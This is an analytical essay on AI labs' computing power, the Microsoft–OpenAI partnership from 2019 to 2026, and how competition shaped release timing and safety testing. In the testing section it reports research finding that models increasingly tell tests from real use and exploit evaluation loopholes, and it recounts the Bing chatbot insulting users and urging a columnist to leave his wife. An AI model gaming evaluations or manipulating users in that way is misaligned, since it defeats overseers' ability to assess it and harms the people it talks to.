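Research can grow even if it gets a smaller share of a lab's computing power, as long as the total grows fast enough. OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of about 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If research got half of the later total, it would have 870,000, more than twice what OpenAI had for all purposes a year earlier. A million H100s could support dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, so a lab this large can try many ideas in parallel.

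Research and inference are also becoming harder to separate, because labs now use AI agents to write code and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether such agents could accelerate progress without additional chips. In his model, this requires both that AI take over a growing share of research tasks and that each chip be able to do more and more of that work. He measures both as returns to research, where a return above 1 means that a doubling of research effort yields more than enough progress to produce the next doubling. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks (with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the work done per chip (0.45 to 2.52).

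Progress accelerated in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. But his model includes only the compute that runs the automated researchers, not the compute they would need for experiments and training. If those needs hold research back, the true chance of acceleration is lower. Even if progress did accelerate, a lab with more chips could run more automated researchers, so having a large supplier would still be an advantage.

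### Who owns the compute and who uses it

The five largest owners, all American, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that companies in China owned just over 5 percent, less than each of the four largest American owners. That figure excludes chips smuggled past US export controls and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Ownership says little about who gets to use the chips. Epoch AI credits rented capacity to the cloud company that owns it, even when an AI lab has the use of it. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out again, and Meta, one of the largest owners, also rents from Google and CoreWeave. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains, and Google DeepMind has to share the rest with products such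 as search and advertising. Estimates of use at the end of 2025 therefore give a very different picture:

| Lab | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

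Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, yet its lab may have had less compute than OpenAI, which owned almost none. The table also leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Amazon use to run the labs' models for their own cloud customers. Including them might add roughly a quarter to the totals for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Both kinds of estimate convert chips into H100 equivalents using their theoretical peak speed, which can differ from their speed in actual use. Ownership figures also count chips when the manufacturer sells them. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes.

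Cloud market shares measure what customers pay for rented computing of every kind, including ordinary storage and databases. Amazon's share fell from 29 to 26 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Google's rose from 13 to 16 percent, as Haranas reported. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled over that year, and Amazon's grew 39 percent. Together with Microsoft, they hold about 61 percent of the market, the same as in 2023, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). A company's use of its own data centers does not count, so Meta has no share even though it owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Anthropic has 2 percent, though it owns very little hardware, because it sells services that run on other companies' chips.

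### The limits on adding compute

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, much more slowly than the fivefold growth in training compute. OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry only temporarily, by taking a larger share of its chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two labs start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

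Data centers also need a lot of power and take time to build. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI has forecast that it will have more than 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a lab that starts one now won't be able to train models in it before late 2028. A cloud partner can shorten this wait by giving the lab space in data centers it has already built or started building.

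Money could run short as well. Industry spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of the five big owners would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If the labs used up the world's spare compute and still wanted to quadruple theirs every year, that spending would have to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

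Demand for compute already exceeds supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough compute to serve all customers. By May, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens the world can serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Shortages make a cloud partnership more valuable to the lab that has one. But some of the chips that lab gets would otherwise have gone to other labs, so the partnership may speed up that lab more than the field as a whole.

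Labs may also run short of text. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) argues that good text, rather than compute, now limits the first stage of training. It tests a technique that uses extra compute to learn more from the same text. Ordinary models needed more compute to match the results by training repeatedly on the same text, provided that both kinds of model had enough distinct text for their size. The largest model tested had only 778 million weights, far fewer than today's leading models. If the technique also works at their scale, labs could keep improving models by adding compute after good text runs out.

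### Measuring the pace

Whether partnerships change the pace of AI development depends partly on how one measures that pace. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But labs can train models to do well on benchmarks, which raises their scores faster than their usefulness. A single score also hides differences between tasks. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At the recent rate, that lead equals about seven weeks of progress. On software engineering alone, however, Claude led by 167 to 164.

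METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Tadepalli notes that this length has doubled every four to seven months. Over a year, tasks would grow 3.3-fold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one. The tasks are mostly in software and research, so the trend may not hold for other work. A model that fails half the time at four-hour tasks also can't replace someone who has to get them right.

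The time between releases is the easiest measure of pace to observe but the least reliable, because a lab can spread one advance over several models or hold back a finished model. Version numbers don't help much either. GPT-6 Astra scored only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI, which is about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate.

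## Bing, Bard and the effect of rivalry on release dates

Microsoft's leaders worried about falling behind Google in AI more than three years before ChatGPT's release. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates about this. The email became public five years later through the US government's antitrust case against Google's search business, as Confino (2024) reported.

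In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) admitted that he had dismissed the work of OpenAI and Google's two AI labs while they were competing to build game-playing programs. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. One was Google's BERT, which had 340 million weights. Microsoft had the published design but needed about six months to train its own version because its computing infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had BERT for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. Scott saw the results in Google's search answers and in Gmail's sentence completion, which he called "scarily good". He judged Microsoft to be several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

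Nadella replied to Scott's email the same day, copying in the finance chief, and said it explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month. This is strong evidence that a rival's progress prompted the investment, since the two men were writing privately and before they had to defend the decision. But nothing is legible on the last two of the public copy's four pages, so they may have had other reasons too. Scott was also worried that Google's products were better, as any competitor would be. His email was about Microsoft's ability to train models, not when it would release one.

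### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series because the stronger GPT-4, which had finished training in August, was still in testing. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had ordered the chatbot in mid-November, partly because some of them feared that a rival would release one first. Employees had it ready about two weeks later. If the newspaper's unnamed sources were right, fear of a rival brought forward the launch that started the episode. But OpenAI already had the underlying model, so the decision gave the public earlier access without advancing what OpenAI could build.

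In December the Times reported that Google's managers had responded with a "code red", though chief executive Sundar Pichai later said he had not issued one himself. In January the newspaper described a Google presentation with plans to show more than 20 AI products that year. According to the presentation, Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted in releasing AI, and a "Green Lane" would speed up the reviews that checked whether products were fair and ethical. This is some of the best evidence that a company shortened a safety step because of a competitor. A company can speed up reviews without making them worse by adding reviewers or removing pointless paperwork, but a greater tolerance for risk is harder to explain that way.

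### The launches of February 2023

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6. The next day Microsoft showed nearly 100 journalists and analysts a new version of its Bing search engine built with OpenAI's technology. *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered search* (Oreskovic, 2023) describes the event. Nadella told the audience that a "race starts today". In an interview with The Verge, he said he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

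Microsoft also had an ordinary commercial motive. It told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Google held most of that market, so Microsoft could gain a lot at little risk. Companies in every industry try to take business from a dominant rival, and Nadella's talk of a race was also good publicity. His remark about making Google dance fits an arms race better, because he expected his launch to force a response.

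The launch won Microsoft little market share. That October, Nadella testified in the antitrust case that AI had not dramatically changed Bing's share (Fortune, 2023). He had some reason to play down the gains, since Google was arguing that chatbots had made search more competitive. But he was under oath, and search traffic had not shifted much.

In its first public appearance, a Google advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell almost 8 percent on February 8, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. The error probably explains only part of the fall, because investors had also just seen Microsoft's launch and a Google presentation in Paris that disappointed many of them. Bing also made mistakes in its demonstration. According to Fortune (2023), CNN found that Bing attributed answers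 to sources that did not contain the information.

Google almost certainly chose the day of the Bard announcement with Microsoft in mind, but it waited six weeks, until March 21, to open Bard to the public in the United States and Britain. Bloomberg reported that some employees who tried the chatbot in the meantime begged the company not to launch it. Google's AI governance lead overruled members of her own team who had concluded that Bard was not ready. She said a group of senior leaders had made the final decision and approved only a limited experiment.

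### What Microsoft knew about the Bing chatbot

Within days, Bing's chatbot was insulting some users and declaring its love for others. In a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft's main remedy was to make users start a new conversation after several turns (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft's executives argued that only public use could have revealed these faults. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes vice president Yusuf Mehdi's remark to Axios that "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Scott called the problems "impossible to discover in the lab". But Microsoft had already tried the chatbot outside the lab, and more months of testing would have helped only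 if the company had read the results. A user in India complained about the chatbot's behavior in November 2022, according to Fortune (2023). Semafor found a post on a Microsoft forum in which a tester said the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". A customer service representative who replied to a complaint did not seem to know what the product was. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, first said there had been no such negative feedback, then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

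OpenAI had also warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Microsoft, whose contract let it use OpenAI's models in its own products, went ahead. The partnership therefore made an early release possible, since OpenAI could not hold the model back alone.

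### The test in India

Microsoft says that in 2021 it and OpenAI set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release, and that they used these processes for GPT-4.

In a 2024 New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4. Kokotajlo said that when reports of strange behavior reached the board, it did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. The Times later updated the article to report that Shaw had reversed his denial. He said that Bing had run a small test in India with an early version of GPT-4, which the board had not reviewed beforehand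 but later approved.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also described the Indian deployment in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The deployment was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly fire Sam Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Helen Toner, then a board member, said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI responded that an independent review had found that the firing was not over product safety or the pace of development.

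Microsoft has admitted that it skipped a safety review, but its reason is unclear. The complaint from November 2022 may have concerned a different model, because Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India since late 2020. If the GPT-4 test began before ChatGPT came out, Microsoft cannot have skipped the review in response to ChatGPT's success. It may already have been racing Google, as Scott's email suggests, or a product team may have considered a small trial too minor for the board to review.

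At the trial, Musk's lawyers made a similar allegation about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. They alleged that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, an expert on nonprofit organizations testified that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming the lawyers could prove it. Campbell conceded on the stand that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's competing lab.

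### OpenAI's six months of safety work

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 is the main evidence against a general rush. The company said it spent six months making the model safer before announcing it on March 14, 2023. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content. A lab determined to release every model as soon as possible would not have held back its best one for more than half a year, especially while ChatGPT was getting so much press.

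In the system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI listed the risk that a race would lower safety standards as one reason for the long preparation. It asked expert forecasters how different launch plans might affect such a race. They predicted that quieter publicity and another six months of delay, which OpenAI did not adopt, would both reduce the acceleration of the race.

Bing users, however, had access to GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it. Microsoft confirmed in March that the new Bing had been running the model for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). These users got an early version roughly five or six months after training ended in August, while OpenAI was still working on the model it would release under its own name. The six months therefore describe OpenAI's product better than they describe the public's first access to GPT-4.

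### Testing time since 2024

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, include races among the conditions that make every kind of AI risk worse, because they create pressure to deploy systems before adequate testing. Reports about OpenAI's later models seem to fit this, but the figures cover different kinds of work:

| Model | Release | Reported time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
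| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | OpenAI's work to make the model safer |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | Tests for severe risks under a new safety framework |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week | The access that some testers reportedly had |

GPT-4o is the clearest case in which a rival influenced the release date and testing was shortened. OpenAI announced it on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference, and The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to announce first. According to the Sun Journal, testers completed the evaluations in a single week despite complaints from employees, though many of those employees expected the model to pass anyway. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

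A person familiar with the testing of o3, a reasoning model, told reporters that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important. "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster," the person said, according to Windows Central. This pressure comes from customers, but it goes together with pressure from rivals when customers can switch to a competitor. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some OpenAI researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. METR, which evaluated o3 before its release, wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance from the model, so a short evaluation can underestimate what a model can do.

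By December 2025 OpenAI was the company under pressure. After Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" of his own and postponed other projects to improve ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2, which came out on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in preparation for months and the code red was not why it came out that week. In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released new coding models within minutes of each other. The companies were plainly watching each other's schedules, but moving a launch by minutes or even days takes little time away from testing.

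A lab may also learn less from a week of testing than it used to. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. They also report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards instead of delaying them. This saves time, but the public's safety then depends on safeguards that the companies have also had to test quickly.

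### Earlier releases and faster progress

Shorter testing makes models arrive sooner but does not necessarily make them improve faster. Suppose a lab finishes a better model every 12 months, starting in month 0, and tests each one for six months before release. The public gets new models in months 6, 18 and 30. If the lab cuts testing to one month after the first model, the releases come in months 6, 13 and 25. The first gap shrinks to seven months, but the next is 12 months again because the lab is still training models at the same rate.

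An early release can still affect the next model indirectly. A successful release attracts money for compute. Within two months of ChatGPT's launch, for example, Microsoft agreed to invest about $10 billion more in OpenAI. But a hurried release can also take engineers away from the next model to fix the current product.

Google also responded by merging its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. Pichai said that pooling their researchers and computing power would significantly accelerate progress. The merger is better evidence than Bard's launch that rivalry affected AI capability, though Google might eventually have combined the labs anyway to stop them from competing for the same chips.

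## Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI used all three large cloud companies before it signed an exclusive contract with Microsoft. GeekWire traced the early deals through documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2016 OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud, under a deal for $50 million worth of computing at a price of $10 million. That November it announced a switch to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, after Sam Altman negotiated a donation of $50 million in computing over three years. In 2017 OpenAI asked for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips to train a program that played the video game Dota 2. According to Sherwood News, Altman wanted discounts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Microsoft's cloud executives refused because of the cost, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

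Musk lost the case in May 2026, as The Information reported. The exhibits are a partial record because his lawyers picked them to support his claims. But many are private messages from years before the lawsuit, and these are better evidence of motives than the testimony of executives defending their decisions in court.

### The 2019 investment and the first supercomputer

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft also got a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and an option to invest another billion. Google's lead in training AI models was one reason for the deal, but Microsoft also wanted a demanding customer like the one Google already had in its own labs. In a June 2019 memo to the board, described by GeekWire, Kevin Scott wrote that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload" so that the company could learn what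 infrastructure to build.

Microsoft had no machine like the one OpenAI wanted and wasn't sure that Azure could run one without breaking, according to a Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished. Renting a few chips to each of thousands of customers is much easier than using all the chips to train one model. In training, each chip does part of the calculation, and the chips must exchange results before any of them can continue, so one slow connection can delay the whole machine. The chips also draw power at the same moment, so Microsoft had to rearrange its servers to prevent outages.

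The two companies built their first AI supercomputer within six months, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, the language model it introduced in 2020. In May of that year, Microsoft announced that it had built a machine "exclusively for OpenAI", with 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 CPU cores. Microsoft said it ranked among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers.

In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, a commitment it did not disclose for almost two years. It also linked tens of thousands of Nvidia's newer A100 chips for OpenAI. Scott Guthrie, who ran Microsoft's cloud business, told Bloomberg that the project had probably cost more than several hundred million dollars.

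### The 2023 extension and its conditions

Microsoft added $10 billion in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, and remained the exclusive cloud provider. ChatGPT's success cannot have been the original reason. Nadella was preparing the investment in April 2022, when he wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, as GeekWire reported from the trial. (In the 1980s IBM let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up the more valuable company.)

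Altman told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment in OpenAI. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that this was the goal people cited most in 2022. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. In January 2023, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT.

OpenAI capped what its investors could earn and reserved the rest for the nonprofit that controlled it. In principle, a cap makes investors less willing to pay for expensive training runs. This one was so high that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, doubted it was much of a constraint. She expected Microsoft to make most of its money by selling computing to OpenAI. In January 2023, Microsoft's president told its board that a $13 billion investment could return up to $92 billion, about seven times as much. That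 limit was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025.

The contract also provided that Microsoft would lose access to later models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed on a financial test as well, under which AGI meant a system able to earn $100 billion in profits for early investors. Microsoft does not seem to have held back because of the clause, although an investor has less reason to finance the last stage of development if it expects to lose its rights just as the technology pays off. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company's total spending on OpenAI, including data centers, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026.

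Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it could block major changes to the company's structure because it had put in most of the capital. Wetter said Microsoft had never rejected a request. The right still gave Microsoft bargaining power in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-profit company with a more conventional one. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made its funding conditional on that change, so OpenAI could have lost money it needed for compute if Microsoft had refused.

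### When Microsoft's supply ran short

ChatGPT outgrew its computing capacity within two months of its launch. Altman told Nadella in early 2023 that the service had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. In June 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI brought in Oracle, a database company with a smaller cloud business than Microsoft's, to provide extra capacity through Azure.

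By that October the shortage was causing conflict. The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees were complaining about how little computing power Microsoft provided, and that some said Microsoft would be to blame if another lab reached AGI first. According to The Information, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that Microsoft had not moved fast enough, and Altman worried about falling behind Musk's lab, xAI. A rival's data centers made OpenAI want more of its own, which fits Richardson's description of an arms race, but OpenAI also had customers it could not serve and would have wanted more chips even without xAI.

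Microsoft had reason to be careful about building so much capacity for one customer, since OpenAI's revenue was only about $2 billion in 2023. But a lab that expects to grow tenfold will want more capacity than a cautious supplier is willing to build.

On January 21, 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new order first but could use another supplier if Microsoft declined. The same day, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a venture that planned to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years, $100 billion of it immediately.

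Other contracts followed quickly. OpenAI signed an $11.9 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave in March. Reuters reported that OpenAI had agreed in May to rent computing from Google, and that its contract with Microsoft had previously blocked such a deal. In July, Oracle agreed to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for Stargate, more than twice OpenAI's total capacity at the end of that year. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI would pay Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years, starting in 2027. That averages about $60 billion a year, roughly three times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

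### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI completed its conversion on October 28, 2025, and removed the caps on investors' returns. Under a new agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

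An independent panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would cover models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Until then, Azure would also remain the exclusive host of OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the models into their own software.

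These terms reduced OpenAI's incentive to declare AGI early but did not remove it, because its revenue payments to Microsoft would still stop once the panel agreed.

### Amazon, and the end of exclusive sales

Six days later OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion computing contract with Amazon. In February 2026 it extended the contract by $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) explains that Amazon would pay $15 billion at once and the rest only if OpenAI met certain conditions, reportedly linked to a stock market listing or AGI. The spending is circular, because Amazon agreed to invest in a customer that had promised it $138 billion in total, nearly three times the most that Amazon might invest.

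But Amazon still could not host OpenAI's ordinary "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without remembering earlier ones. In a joint statement on the day of the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Azure remained the only host for these APIs. Even requests made through Amazon would run on Azure. OpenAI could by then buy compute from any provider, so Azure's exclusivity mainly restricted where OpenAI could sell access to its models.

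Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on April 27, 2026, so that OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. New products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) gives the share as 20 percent. The Information reported a cap of $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion in revenue at that rate. The payments continue regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, so it can no longer end them by declaring that it has achieved AGI.

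Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products on Azure. Microsoft's shares fell about 3 percent that day.

| From | Where OpenAI could get compute | Where it could sell its models | Effect of an AGI declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
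| July 2019 | Microsoft, or others through Microsoft | Directly or through Azure | Microsoft loses access to later models |
| January 2025 | Anywhere, if Microsoft declined to supply new capacity | No major change | No change |
| October 2025 | Anywhere | API on Azure, with a few exceptions; some other products on any cloud | If a panel agrees, exclusivity and revenue sharing end, but Microsoft keeps its rights to models |
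| April 2026 | Anywhere | Any cloud, normally Azure first | None on revenue sharing or Microsoft's license to models |

Fortune (2026) reported that the April terms would let OpenAI secure more compute. OpenAI had already been free to choose its suppliers since October, so the new terms could help only indirectly, by bringing in customers and investors.

Amazon soon began selling OpenAI's models. On October 21, 2026, Google agreed to offer them beside its own Gemini models, and customers could pay with money they had already committed to Google's cloud. The analyst Mike Leone, quoted in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026), took the deal as a sign that Google was confident Gemini could win customers even with OpenAI "sitting right next to it". Google began with an invitation-only preview of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which customers could use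 for development and internal tests but not in finished products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). General sales were due to start within weeks.

Microsoft kept OpenAI's business after it lost exclusivity. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of the company's total and more than it made from Xbox.

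### Could OpenAI have trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 without Microsoft?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the company's work with Azure on supercomputers "crucial" in a 2023 article published by Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI. The size of the training runs is a more independent check on his claim.

GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 calculations to train. If each GPU in Microsoft's 2020 supercomputer averaged 30 trillion calculations a second, a plausible speed for the Nvidia chips that OpenAI used, all 10,000 would have finished in about 12 days. A cluster of 1,000 would have needed four months. Training on either cluster would have cost around $9 million at about $3 per GPU-hour, a typical list price at the time. OpenAI could probably have found that money elsewhere, since in 2018 it was trying to raise $500 million. It had also already moved its Dota project from Microsoft to Google.

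OpenAI had to run many experiments as well as the final training run, and find a supplier that could connect enough chips. A reasonable guess is that without Microsoft it would have trained GPT-3 some months later, perhaps up to a year.

OpenAI did not disclose the hardware or compute it used to train GPT-4, as DatacenterDynamics noted when the model came out. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, more than 60 times as many as GPT-3. That would have taken more than two years on the 2020 supercomputer. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so it depended on the much larger system that Microsoft built from A100s.

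It is unclear whether anyone else could have built such a system for OpenAI in time. Nadella testified that other potential investors had passed on OpenAI, Quartz reported. Altman told the court that only a for-profit company could have raised enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). His co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified that a big computer was impossible without funding, according to Courthouse News. All three had reasons to defend the deal. In private, Scott had worried in 2018 that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff". Microsoft therefore thought that OpenAI had an alternative, though Amazon might not have offered close to $1 billion.

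Google had the necessary machines. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, a language model three times the size of GPT-3, trained on 6,144 of its own chips. But by supplying OpenAI, Google would have equipped a direct competitor to its own labs. If Amazon had started a year later than Microsoft and learned at the same speed, GPT-4 would have arrived about a year late. This is a guess about one alternative, but the case for a substantial delay is much stronger for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.

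A year's delay at OpenAI would have set the whole field back by less than a year, because Google was also training large models. It would probably have had a bigger effect on what the public could use, since Google released its models slowly until it had to respond to ChatGPT.

Microsoft's work for OpenAI also helped other developers. Its engineers designed the system so that Microsoft could later sell the same kind of infrastructure to any customer who wanted to train a large model. Scott compared this to carmakers developing technology for Formula 1 and later putting it in ordinary cars.

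### Did exclusivity hold OpenAI back later?

Exclusivity probably sped OpenAI up at first. A supplier is more willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an unusual machine if its customer can't take the next order to a competitor. By 2024 other companies knew how to build such machines and wanted OpenAI's business, so OpenAI gave up more by relying on one supplier.

OpenAI's 2025 contracts are good evidence that the restriction mattered. If Microsoft had been supplying everything OpenAI wanted at a competitive price, OpenAI would have had little reason to sign with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Amazon within ten months. GeekWire quotes Friar as saying that having several suppliers gave OpenAI "resilience and, critically, compute certainty". She did not say how much sooner OpenAI would have had the compute without the old contract.

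A shortage of compute can slow both research and releases. In October 2024 a Reddit user asked Altman why the next major model was taking so long. He replied that OpenAI's models had become complex and that it faced hard decisions about how to divide its compute among many ideas. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it had run out of GPUs, so it gave the model first to subscribers who paid $200 a month and made other subscribers wait about a week. That delay was trivial, and slower research could have set OpenAI back much further, but outsiders can't see which experiments it postponed.

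The earlier estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that one doubling of training compute is worth about one and a half to four months of progress. If exclusivity had left OpenAI with half the compute it could otherwise have used, it would have fallen behind by roughly that much. The delay would have grown longer only if the shortfall in compute from Microsoft had kept widening each year.

### Before and after

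OpenAI's compute did not grow much faster after its contract with Microsoft loosened. By OpenAI's own figures, its capacity tripled from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later, while Microsoft still had exclusivity, then slightly more than tripled to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew roughly fourfold or a little more in each of those years.

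But 2025 is too early to judge the new contracts, because large data centers take about two years to build and the reported Oracle payments do not begin until 2027. OpenAI was already running early training and inference at Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, by July 2025, but construction there had begun well before the project was announced in January.

OpenAI's releases became more frequent. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra followed within 13 months. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are a better guide to the pace of development than version numbers, which a company can assign as it likes. Epoch AI found that these scores began to rise faster around April 2024, about nine months before Microsoft gave up exclusive supply. The looser contract therefore cannot have started the acceleration, though extra compute may have helped to sustain it.

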